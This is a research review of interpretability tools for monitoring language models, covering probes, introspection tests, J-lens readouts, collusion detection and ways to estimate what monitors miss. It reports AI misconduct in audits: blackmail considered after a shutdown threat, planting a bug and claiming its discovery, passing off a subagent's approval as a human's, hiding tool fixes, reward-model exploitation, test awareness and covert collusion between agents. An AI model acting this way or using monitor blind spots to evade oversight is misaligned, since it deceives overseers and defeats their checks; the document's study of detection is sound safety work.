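A probe can find information that the model never uses, or learn a pattern of its own from the training examples. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes can give plausible-looking results even on untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A probe therefore needs to outperform a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network or a classifier that sees only the answer's surface features.

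Such comparisons can remove much of the apparent gap. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten surface features of an answer predicted its correctness in new settings at least as well as probes did. This could matter for the answers Gekhman and colleagues added from the database, which may look different from those the model wrote.

According to the same paper, most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. When a model judges whether something is valid, the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" is usually larger for valid items. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this gap scored between 0.887 and 0.980 at separating valid from invalid items. A probe improved on this by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models still gave many wrong answers because their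 threshold for answering "yes" was badly placed. Adjusting this threshold fixed the problem, just as correcting for people's caution recovers what they noticed but denied seeing.

This objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues than against studies that compare a probe only with the model's final answer. *K* depends on the order of the scores, so a badly placed switching point wouldn't lower it, and their probe still did better than the model's own "True" judgements. The two results may differ because one concerns obscure facts and the other a controlled test of validity. Given both results, anyone who claims that a monitor of outputs misses something should test a monitor that has the output probabilities as well as the words.

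A probe might also pick up which answers are plausible to any model. To test this, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations for the same questions and answers. In mathematics, probes on the model's own activations did no better. On factual questions where the models disagreed, they did better in all nine comparisons, so some of the factual information was specific to the model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting failures: the average failure rate of five other models on a question predicted failure better than any probe.

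None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. Showing that requires an intervention, such as pushing an activation along the direction the probe has identified and checking whether the model's answer changes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites Li et al. (2023) and Simhi et al. (2024), in which interventions on such states led models to give the right answer. They show that later layers can respond to the information, but the model may not respond when the information is at its normal strength.

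Removing information from a model tests more directly whether the model ordinarily uses it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off individual neurons, the smallest units of a model's layers, to see which ones a recalled fact depended on. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. If removing one component has no effect, the model may be using another. Removal is also less informative about answers the model never gives, since it can't make them rarer, but it could still show whether the model becomes less likely to call such an answer true.

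Even a probe that reads information the model uses may not measure what it is named for. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's representations that separated true from false answers to ordinary questions. After a prompt announcing "opposite day", the representations changed greatly along this direction. The researchers suggest that it may track which behaviour the model takes to be correct, which normally coincides with the truth. A monitor trained on ordinary conversations could therefore be wrong when the user sets up a game or a role.

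### Asking the model about its own state

A monitor that questions the model needs no probe, but it relies on the model to report its state accurately. One way to check this accuracy is to inject a concept, as in the "lightning" test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published tests of this kind in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and injection strength. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

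A model might name a concept without detecting it, because adding a vector for "lightning" could by itself make the word more likely. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four conditions that Lindsey set for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not infer the state from strange text it has already written. The report must also come from a representation of the state, rather than from translating the state directly into words. The last condition is hard to test, and the evidence for it is indirect.

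A model can detect a state without naming it correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore uses separate rates for detection, false alarms and correct naming. It tests 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and divides them into 242 with a detection rate of at least 32% and 258 with a lower rate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify it. A monitor might get a useful warning from such a model but no indication of the cause.

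Other models did much worse. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports varying the layer and strength of the injection without finding a case that met Lindsey's strict standard. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a representation of pain into models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 control trials where it had only the text to work from. Without that control, the four reports would have looked like weak evidence of introspection.

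A model can hold information that it denies having. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed earlier text, then asked it about them. The model normally denied any injection, though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information its answers carried about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.2 bits, so the model was still often wrong about the content.

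Models' reports about their ordinary states are no more dependable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares what models say about language with the probabilities they assign to it, and finds no sign that they have privileged access to their own knowledge. In *Knowing Without Naming*, models could report that an answer was on the tip of the tongue. Gemma 3 27B did so 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, but a separate count that didn't rely on these reports varied only about fourfold across models. The number of reports depended more on a model's family than on its internal state.

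In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of the injection tests on a wide range of models. He calls the evidence "fairly messy" and thinks that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Outsiders can't alter the activations of the most promising models, so he puts the burden on researchers at the companies that own them to show that those models are different.

### One concept in two forms

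Detection rates also depend on how a concept is injected into the activations. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Claude usually reported a concept injected as a J-lens vector, but rarely did so when only the part of the concept outside the J-space was injected. A tester who injected only J-lens vectors would therefore overestimate how much a monitor can detect by asking Claude.

*J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, interprets the experiment in which Claude named Victor Hugo as an author after the swap from Spanish to French, but still continued the passage in Spanish, as showing the same division. It suggests that Claude has two routes for using one fact, only one of which supports explicit report. This is plausible, but the swap left the passage itself unchanged, so Claude may have used a second copy of the same representation rather than a different form.

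### The comparison with partial report

Sperling's study and the one by Gekhman and colleagues each tested a single store of information in two ways and measured the difference between the results. Sperling compared whole report with partial report, and Gekhman and colleagues compared scores from a model's outputs with scores from a probe.

The extra letters in Sperling's experiment were reportable, because the tone indicated only which row to report and the observers had to name the letters themselves. The extra facts that a probe finds may not be reportable, since the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with known answers and the model doesn't have to say anything. For example, a probe trained on labelled invoices might detect fraud from details in the invoice model's activations that the model had never connected with fraud.

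*On the Tip of the Tongue* describes a closer equivalent to cueing with a tone. The tester supplies the first token of the right answer and the model has to produce the rest, so the test needs no probe that could add learning of its own. Unlike a tone, this cue gives away part of the answer. To control for this, the paper also gives the model wrong first tokens that suit the same type of answer and were as likely as the right one before the cue.

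Gekhman and colleagues chose their four kinds of fact because they were hard to guess, rather than sampling at random from everything the models store. The gap they found between what the models store and what they state applies only to those facts, and a better probe might find a larger one.

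## Safety audits that read Claude's reportable states

An auditor who wants to know whether a model suspected a test, or meant to deceive someone, usually has no record to check the answer against. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens in six audits of Claude models and on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The J-lens lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, and in all eight cases it listed relevant words that the model had not yet written. Studies that could count failures as well as successes had more mixed results.

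### The blackmail test

In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that the executive who plans to shut Claude down that day is having an affair. The researchers want to see whether Claude threatens to reveal the affair.

Before Claude wrote anything, the readout for the emails about the affair contained "leverage", "scandal" and "black", which was probably the start of "blackmail". For the shutdown announcement, it contained "threat" and "survival". The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that Claude had recognised the situation as invented.

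Words such as "leverage" do not show what Claude would do, because a model may need the same words to reject an opportunity for blackmail as to take it. Claude attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, so a monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of coming blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

To find out whether recognising the test affected Claude's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", that had appeared in the readouts. They removed the vectors for these tokens from the middle layers at every position, then ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. Claude wrote that it was being tested in 3% of the altered runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, up from none. It still refused in most runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

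Neel Nanda, in his response in Dehaene and colleagues, suggests a less interesting explanation. Removing the vectors may simply stop Claude from writing words like "test", and Claude may then behave differently because it has not written that it is in a test. Forbidding it to output those words might have had a similar effect. Nanda still expects some real effect, because Claude attempted no blackmail even in the original runs where it did not mention a test.

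The run counts offer some support for his last point. About 52 of the original runs contained no mention of a test, compared with about 175 of the altered ones. If all 13 attempts came from those 175, the rate was about 7%, and 52 runs at that rate would produce about four attempts. The chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they share six prompts, and the 52 original runs may have been unusual in other ways. The researchers also compared the ablation only with no ablation, so we don't know what effect removing 28 unrelated words would have had.

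### Five other audits of Claude

The most useful readout came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and it chose research on interpreting AI models. The auditor returned fake search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored them and described research progress it had made up.

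The readout over the search results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Claude had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants in a model's input to control the model. Someone who read only this answer might instead suspect Claude of covering up bad news about its maker. Nanda says he would not have thought of the prompt injection explanation on a first reading, but he suspects another language model could have reached it from a list of the top words at each position. The readout does not explain why Claude invented the progress.

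The other four cases, including the falsified score file described earlier, come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, Claude failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another, Claude had a subagent (a helper model working under it) approve an action, then presented the approval as a human's. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

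In the last case, a tool returned a wrong result and Claude replaced it with the right one without telling anyone. The lens showed "secret" just after the wrong result, but it had shown "hiding" before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that flagged "hiding" would have raised an alarm before Claude had anything to hide. Nanda considers these cases circumstantial evidence that the lens could help detect deception.

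### Why these cases give no miss rate

Relevant words appeared in all six audits, but this does not mean that the lens would work in most audits. The researchers selected the cases and knew what Claude had done, so they knew where to look and which words mattered. They don't say how many other incidents they examined, so these six could be all of them or a small fraction. Calculating a miss rate would require choosing the incidents before looking at any readouts, then counting those in which nothing relevant appeared.

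Researchers have begun to use readouts that show nothing as evidence, though such readouts are hard to interpret without a miss rate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how often words related to falsity appear in the J-lens readout while a model answers from a false statement in its prompt. It treats a low count as a sign that the model accepts the statement. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the lens shows disbelief when a model does disbelieve something.

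### Two models trained to misbehave

When researchers have trained a model to misbehave, they know what an audit should find and can compare the model with one without that training. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained first on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks, and then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. The model also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. Later safety training improved its behaviour in chat but did not fully correct it on coding tasks.

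The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions of the model from each stage and to a comparison model without the documents or the later training. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten. One request was for a function to check credit card numbers. When they made each reply begin with "I", the comparison model's readout at that word contained "code" and "request", while the other versions' readouts contained "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately". Across all 40 requests, the comparison model's readouts at this position contained essentially none of the words about deception.

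These words were already common after the model had read the documents but before it had practised cheating on any task, so they may reflect the subject of its training more than an intention to deceive. The lens showed nothing unusual in any version on requests that did not involve code, so an auditor who tried only general conversation would have missed the problem. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this result, because he suspects this kind of misalignment has a strong, simple representation that is easy to detect.

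Training led the other model, from Marks and colleagues, to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have biases such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It aimed to satisfy these biases without telling the user. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words on every type of prompt, including neutral ones such as a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without this aim, and the older logit lens found neither word in the trained model.

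Nanda is very impressed by this case because many researchers had needed some time to find the aim by other means. But he warns that such training can make a model think constantly about the narrow subject it was trained on, so an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find. The researchers also knew which two words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from a list dominated by words like "assistant" and "chat".

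How researchers train such a model can also change what the lens shows. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of a small Llama model with planted medical biases, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor could question each model and use the J-lens or two other tools that work on the model's internals. All three tools helped the auditor identify racial bias, but one of the other two, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, made the auditor's results on age bias worse.

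Among the models with racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more relevant words in the J-lens. In one example, the readout from a more accurate model contained "minimal" and "minimizing" next to the mention of an Asian patient, while the readout from a less accurate model contained only words about the patient's race. A detection rate measured on deliberately trained models may therefore depend on side effects of the training.

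### Unspoken awareness of a test

Developers often report how frequently a model says that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI figures that show how this measure can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 said unprompted that it was being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Yet when AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognized some of these tests only when asked.

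Gurnee and colleagues tried to measure this awareness with a simple J-lens score. They took the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with a natural-language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated unspoken awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts.

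The score agreed fairly well with the autoencoder (AUC 0.853). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At this level of agreement, a threshold that caught four-fifths of the 198 positions would typically also flag about a quarter of the others, or more than 23,000.

The score also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use. This is a useful check, but neither experiment shows whether Claude was aware of being tested at a given moment, because the autoencoder may be wrong too. Nanda finds the results fairly impressive but not conclusive. If the lens indicated awareness during a test, he would think it moderately more likely that the model was aware.

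Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, which gave them a label for each prompt. They also trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. When they told it that it was not being tested, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using 22 scores based on the J-lens.

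| Prompts | AUC of Anthropic's readout | AUC of the best J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Tests of evaluation awareness (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Prompts with cues of a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Probes and a tool that answers questions about activations did no better, with best medians of 0.661 and 0.632. The J-lens's 0.717 is itself inflated, because it comes from the best of 22 scores. On the reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a monitor could have done much better by reading that word instead of the activations.

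This is the most direct evidence that the lens can miss what an auditor needs, but the model is unusual. The model's symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and hardly responded to suspicions about why someone was asking. Training the model not to mention tests may also have weakened the words the J-lens lists. If so, the same could happen to any model whose developer discourages it from talking about tests.

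### Comparison with other readout tools

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated investigator. The investigator received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. It could request a readout at any position. Another language model scored its verdict on each claim out of ten, with five points for the right answer and five for the evidence. The researchers compared these scores with the same investigator's scores when it used a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder.

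The investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims, and worse on one. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, and much worse with the J-lens on the other two.

In one audit, Claude saw a program that rewarded even numbers. When a user then asked for a random odd number, Claude answered 42. The J-lens readout contained "reward" and "contestant", but the investigator found these words too ambiguous to show that Claude was pursuing the reward or suspected a test. The investigator averaged 4.5 points with the J-lens and 10.0 with the natural-language autoencoder. Nanda suggests that single words may be poorly suited to this case, since "reward" can mean many things.

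In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude replied in Russian. The natural-language autoencoder's output indicated that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words that early, so the investigator concluded that Claude had no representation of the user as a Russian speaker. The J-lens averaged 6.0 points, against 9.9 for the autoencoder.

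The investigator may have been wrong to treat an empty readout as proof of absence. But the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that had used the natural-language autoencoder, which gives that tool an advantage. If the autoencoder invented the early Russian content, the J-lens correctly showed none. The comparison also used the J-lens at only one layer, so words may have appeared at other layers.

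### Collusion between agents

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* tested the lens on groups of four AI agents working on a shared task. In some runs, two of the agents had private instructions to work against the task. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers applied the lens to each colluder's activations just before it replied. The lens showed words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse for 86 of 100 colluders, but also for 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions.

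The lists therefore missed 14 colluders and flagged a third of the honest agents. If one agent in 100 were colluding, about 38 of every 39 agents flagged would be honest. Words of remorse, such as "apologies" and "regret", appeared for only three honest agents but for 51 colluders, missing almost half of them. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers chose the words from the colluders' readouts. The colluders had also just read instructions to collude, so some of the words may have reflected the prompt.

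In a card game, one agent used small talk to tell another whether a running count of the cards was negative, neutral or high. The receiver correctly identified negative counts in 92% of hands, but words associated with a negative count appeared at the end of the sender's message in only 41%. For high counts, the figures were 81% and 62%. A monitor reading only the end of the message would therefore have missed many of the counts. The receiver did use reportable states to decode the signal, though. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "Negative" and "HOT", the code word for a high count, the receiver mistook 57% of negative hands for high ones, up from 2%.

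The paper also presents J-PACT, a detection method that needs no examples of collusion. It looks for words that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. The table compares J-PACT's average AUC on four models with the averages for a fixed list of 18 suspicious words and for probes trained on labelled examples.

| Type of task | Trained probes | J-PACT | Word list |
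|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group tasks | 0.993 | 0.921 | 0.745 |
| Card game with hidden signals | 0.999 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Tasks where agents had different roles | 0.729 | 0.519 | 0.652 |

J-PACT assumes that honest agents have similar roles, so that only colluders share something extra. When roles differed and the method had only one reply from each agent, it did little better than guessing. The word list's results on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.395 for GPT-OSS-20B, which is worse than guessing, to 0.984 for Llama 3.3 70B. A list that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

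### Training that changes reportable states

In these audits, the researchers looked for words that matched behaviour they already knew about. Gurnee and colleagues also changed what Claude Haiku 4.5 was disposed to say and checked whether its behaviour changed. They interrupted the model partway through many tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They did not ask it to reflect during the later tests.

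One test showed the model a record in which an agent had planted a software bug, and asked for a progress report. The other gave the model a professional role with a secret instruction to deceive the user. The training made the model more honest in both tests, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in its readouts. The researchers then removed the vectors for the ethical and reflective words that had become more common, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second. In the table, a higher score means more dishonesty.

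| Model | Reporting the planted bug | Role with a secret instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the report about the bug, removing the words undid most of the improvement. On the role-play, the trained model's dishonesty score rose to 0.23, a little over halfway back to the original model's 0.38. This overstates the effect, because removing the words also made the original model more dishonest. With the words removed from both models, the trained one was still 0.25 points more honest, compared with 0.33 before.

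Much of the training's effect in the role-play therefore did not depend on the 63 words. The researchers suggest it depended on other words in the J-space or on changes the lens doesn't capture. A monitor watching for the chosen words would have tracked the trained honesty well in one test and poorly in the other, and the word lists would not have revealed the difference.

### Why the researchers do not call this monitoring sufficient

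Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts for human review, since it takes little compute to run and needs no training for each concept. They "do not feel comfortable" calling it sufficient, because a plan's central idea may have no single-token name and well-practised misbehaviour may become automatic. They suggest combining the lens with other tools, such as sparse autoencoders.

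The lens's averaging step may introduce some misleading words, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes filtering out the positions that produce them. This filtering would not reveal computation that never enters the reportable states.

The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks offers limited evidence about whether practice makes misbehaviour invisible. It got a great deal of practice during training, yet deceptive words became more common in its readouts. They became less common after safety training, although some of the misbehaviour remained. But the researchers counted these words at the start of replies and did not test whether the cheating depended on them. If the model would cheat just as often with the words removed, an auditor could use them as a warning about the model but not to tell when it was about to cheat.

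## Estimating what a monitor misses

The audits of Claude show that a readout can contain relevant words, but they don't show how often it would contain none. Testers can use at least five methods to estimate what a monitor misses, and each method measures a share of a different total.

| Method | What the result is a share of | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Variation in the model's activations | A way to rebuild activations from the readout |
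| Clamping | The effect of one kind of intervention | The ability to alter activations |
| Partial report | A list of properties | Stored activations and known answers |
| Planted behaviours | Cases that the tester created | Realistic cases |
| Capture and recapture | Real events | Two monitors that fail independently |

### Variance that a readout leaves unexplained

One way to judge a readout is to rebuild each activation from what the readout contains and measure the error. If *x* is the activation, *x̂* the rebuilt version and *x̄* the average activation, then

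unexplained share = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² ÷ average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A perfect readout scores 0, and one that always gives the average activation scores 1. The J-space explains at most 10% of the variance in any layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a monitor that reads only the J-space leaves at least 90% unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder captures far more of each activation, but it also leaves a remainder, which researchers call dark matter. A monitor that reads the autoencoder's features can't read anything in this remainder.

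The usual measure, the share of variance explained, can make what an autoencoder misses look much too small. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten models with downloadable weights. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, where a few tokens produce enormous values that depend little on what the text is about. The autoencoders reproduced this direction almost perfectly and left 33% of the other variance unexplained. Across the models tested, that figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

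If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it well, a simple correction gives the error everywhere else:

unexplained share outside the dominant direction ≈ total unexplained share ÷ (1 − *w*)

In GPT-2, *w* is 97% and the autoencoders left about 0.4% of the total unexplained. Dividing 0.4% by 1 − *w*, or 0.03, gives about 13%, close to the 14% that Delisle and Tan measured directly. The correction is smaller for some published autoencoders. In Gemma Scope 2, a public set for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

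These percentages also depend on how the autoencoder was built. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder had only four features for every number in an activation and used 64 features at a time. When they removed the dominant direction before training, the unexplained share for Qwen fell by about a third, to roughly 22%.

Adding features helps less and less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research on how models store many features in few dimensions, reports a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

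unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

By this formula, an autoencoder with 16,000 features leaves about 31% unexplained and one with a million leaves 22%. No number of features would bring the unexplained share below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes the researchers tested, and it applies to this kind of autoencoder, not to every possible readout.

A dominant direction could also distort the J-space figure, but the opposite way. Suppose one direction held 80% of the variance in Claude's activations and contained nothing reportable. A J-space that explained 10% of the total variance would then explain half of the remaining variance. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a share of variance is hard to interpret without knowing what produces the variance.

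Variance is also a poor guide to what a model uses. The review describes a direction that had the highest variance at one point in a model but no effect on the output after the first token. One autoencoder still used 593 features to represent it. But the part of a model's activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct can matter. When Marks and colleagues traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects, removing that part severely disrupted the model.

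Even a low share of unexplained variance doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues ran two kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions. The autoencoders explained about two-thirds of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A monitor built on such an autoencoder could reconstruct activations fairly well and still describe them misleadingly.

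### The share of an effect that clamping removes

A tester can change the unreadable part of the activations with and without clamping the readable part, then compare how often the output changes:

share passing through the readable part = (effect without clamp − effect with clamp) ÷ effect without clamp

In the experiment on two-step questions, swapping the part of a concept outside the J-space changed Claude's answer on 28% of trials without the clamp and 6% with it. The clamp removed 22 of the 28 percentage points, so about 79% of this effect passed through the readable part.

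The estimate is less precise than it looks. With 90 questions, the rates correspond to about 25 changed answers without the clamp and five with it. If those five were among the 25, the clamp stopped 20 of 25 changes, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 91%.

The 79% is also a share of only the effect of swapping the unreadable part, not of everything that influenced Claude's answers. It can't be combined with the 61% success rate for swapping the readable J-space part, because the success rates of separate swaps aren't shares of one total. Suppose an answer changes once the evidence for a new concept exceeds 10 units. If the readable part supplies 7 units and the unreadable part supplies 6, neither swap alone changes the answer, though both together would. If they supply 12 and 11, each swap works every time, and the two rates add up to 200%.

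A high share may also describe a very small effect. When Claude had to name an item it had thought of, the clamp reduced the remainder's effect from 5% to zero, so the formula gives 100% for a drop of only five percentage points.

The clamp can bias the result. It keeps "France" at its original strength in the J-space while the tester swaps France for China elsewhere in the activation, so later layers receive conflicting evidence. The clamped word might outweigh an unreadable route that could have changed the answer by itself, which would make 79% too high. The figure could also be too low, if other readable words carried some of the remaining 6%.

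A tester could check for the first error by reversing the experiment, giving the readable part the values it had during the unclamped swap and keeping the rest at its original values. If about 22% of answers changed, the two calculations would agree. A much lower figure would suggest that the clamp had been suppressing another route.

Any such result also depends on which questions are used. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, swapping J-lens vectors changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer on 60% of these 90 questions and on 70% of another set of 50.

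Attribution graphs can also estimate a causal share by tracing influence along paths through a model. They include error nodes, which stand for whatever the tracing tool failed to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a study of an 18-layer model in which 39% of the weighted influence ran through these nodes. The figure for the same model was 63% with a tool of the same size that treated each layer separately, so the difference came from the tool. Neither figure covers the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

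The review warns against comparing such figures with unexplained variance. It also cites Anthropic researchers who judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The "39% unexplained" in one study counts influence along paths, while the "75% unexplained" in the other counts prompts, so the higher figure doesn't show that the second study did worse.

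### Partial report on a stored run

Sperling estimated how many letters people had available by asking about a randomly chosen row. An auditor can do something similar with a language model by saving its activations during an ordinary run and choosing afterwards which property to look for. The auditor needs a list of properties whose true values are known, and tests each one both in the full activations and in the monitor's readout:

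properties available = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × number of properties on the list

The hit rate is how often a method reports a property when it is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one when it is absent. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate corrects for guessing, as the formula for remembered rectangles did in the Amsterdam experiments. Like that formula, this correction assumes that each property is either available or not.

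Suppose an auditor lists 200 yes-or-no facts about invoices, such as whether the bank account is new. The auditor saves 1,000 runs of the invoice-approval model and draws one fact at random for each. Probes trained on other invoices detect a fact in 92% of the runs where it is true and 12% of the runs where it is false. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimate of about 0.80 × 200 = 160 facts that the probes can find in the activations. A word for the fact appears in the J-lens readout in 25% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, so the same calculation gives 0.20 × 200 = 40. If the probes can also find all 40, the monitor misses 120 of the 160 facts, or 75%.

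Sperling could ask about only one row per card because his observers lost the other letters while they reported it. An auditor can test all 200 facts on the same stored run, so sampling is needed only to save work. If the auditor does sample, choosing the facts at random stops them from favouring those that the monitor is likely to show.

The other advantage is that a later question can't alter a stored activation. Phillips's objection to the tone therefore doesn't apply here, as long as the auditor reads the stored numbers directly instead of questioning the model. The saved run must also be an ordinary one, with no question beforehand that could change what the model loads.

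Probes can find information the model never uses, even when the property is chosen afterwards. Board games make this easier to study because the rules fix what there is to know at each move. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained only on written chess moves. Probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at detecting properties of the board from the model's activations, while the best autoencoder features scored 0.48. A monitor limited to single autoencoder features would therefore have missed much of what the activations contained.

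The size of this gap depends on the scoring rule. When the researchers instead combined features to rebuild the whole board, the autoencoders scored 0.85. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11 on the first measure and 0.01 on the second, so most of each score reflected something the chess model had learned.

Probes sometimes failed the same check. On a random network, they scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle. Players lose the right to make this special move as the game goes on, so the number of moves played is a good clue, and a probe can pick it up even from an untrained network. An invoice probe might likewise use the page layout to predict that a bank account is new, even if the model never represented the account.

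To exclude unused information, the auditor can alter each fact in the activations and count it only if the model's decision changes. Suppose that 24 of the 160 available facts affect whether the model approves a payment, and that the readout shows 40 facts, including 18 of those 24. The monitor misses 75% of all the facts in the activations but only 25% of those that affect the decision. This test can still leave out a fact that the model stores in two places, since changing one copy may have no effect.

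The remaining weakness is the auditor's list. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model might represent, and the estimate covers only the 200 facts the auditor included. A list can also include things the model barely represents. In the chess study, even the probes did poorly on six of 15 strategic concepts, so there may have been little for a readout of those concepts to detect.

### Planted cases and the limit on misses

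An auditor who cares about harmful behaviour can plant examples of it and count how many the monitor catches:

share caught = planted cases flagged ÷ planted cases

Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. Suppose an auditor plants fraud in 60 invoices and the monitor flags all of them. A monitor that misses 5% of such cases would still have a 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6% chance of this result. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which the chance of catching every case falls to 5%. For *n* cases with no misses,

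upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the monitor misses none of 60 cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is 4.9%. The rule of three, an approximation, gives 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. If the monitor missed three of the 60, the observed miss rate would be 5%, but the upper limit would be about 12%.

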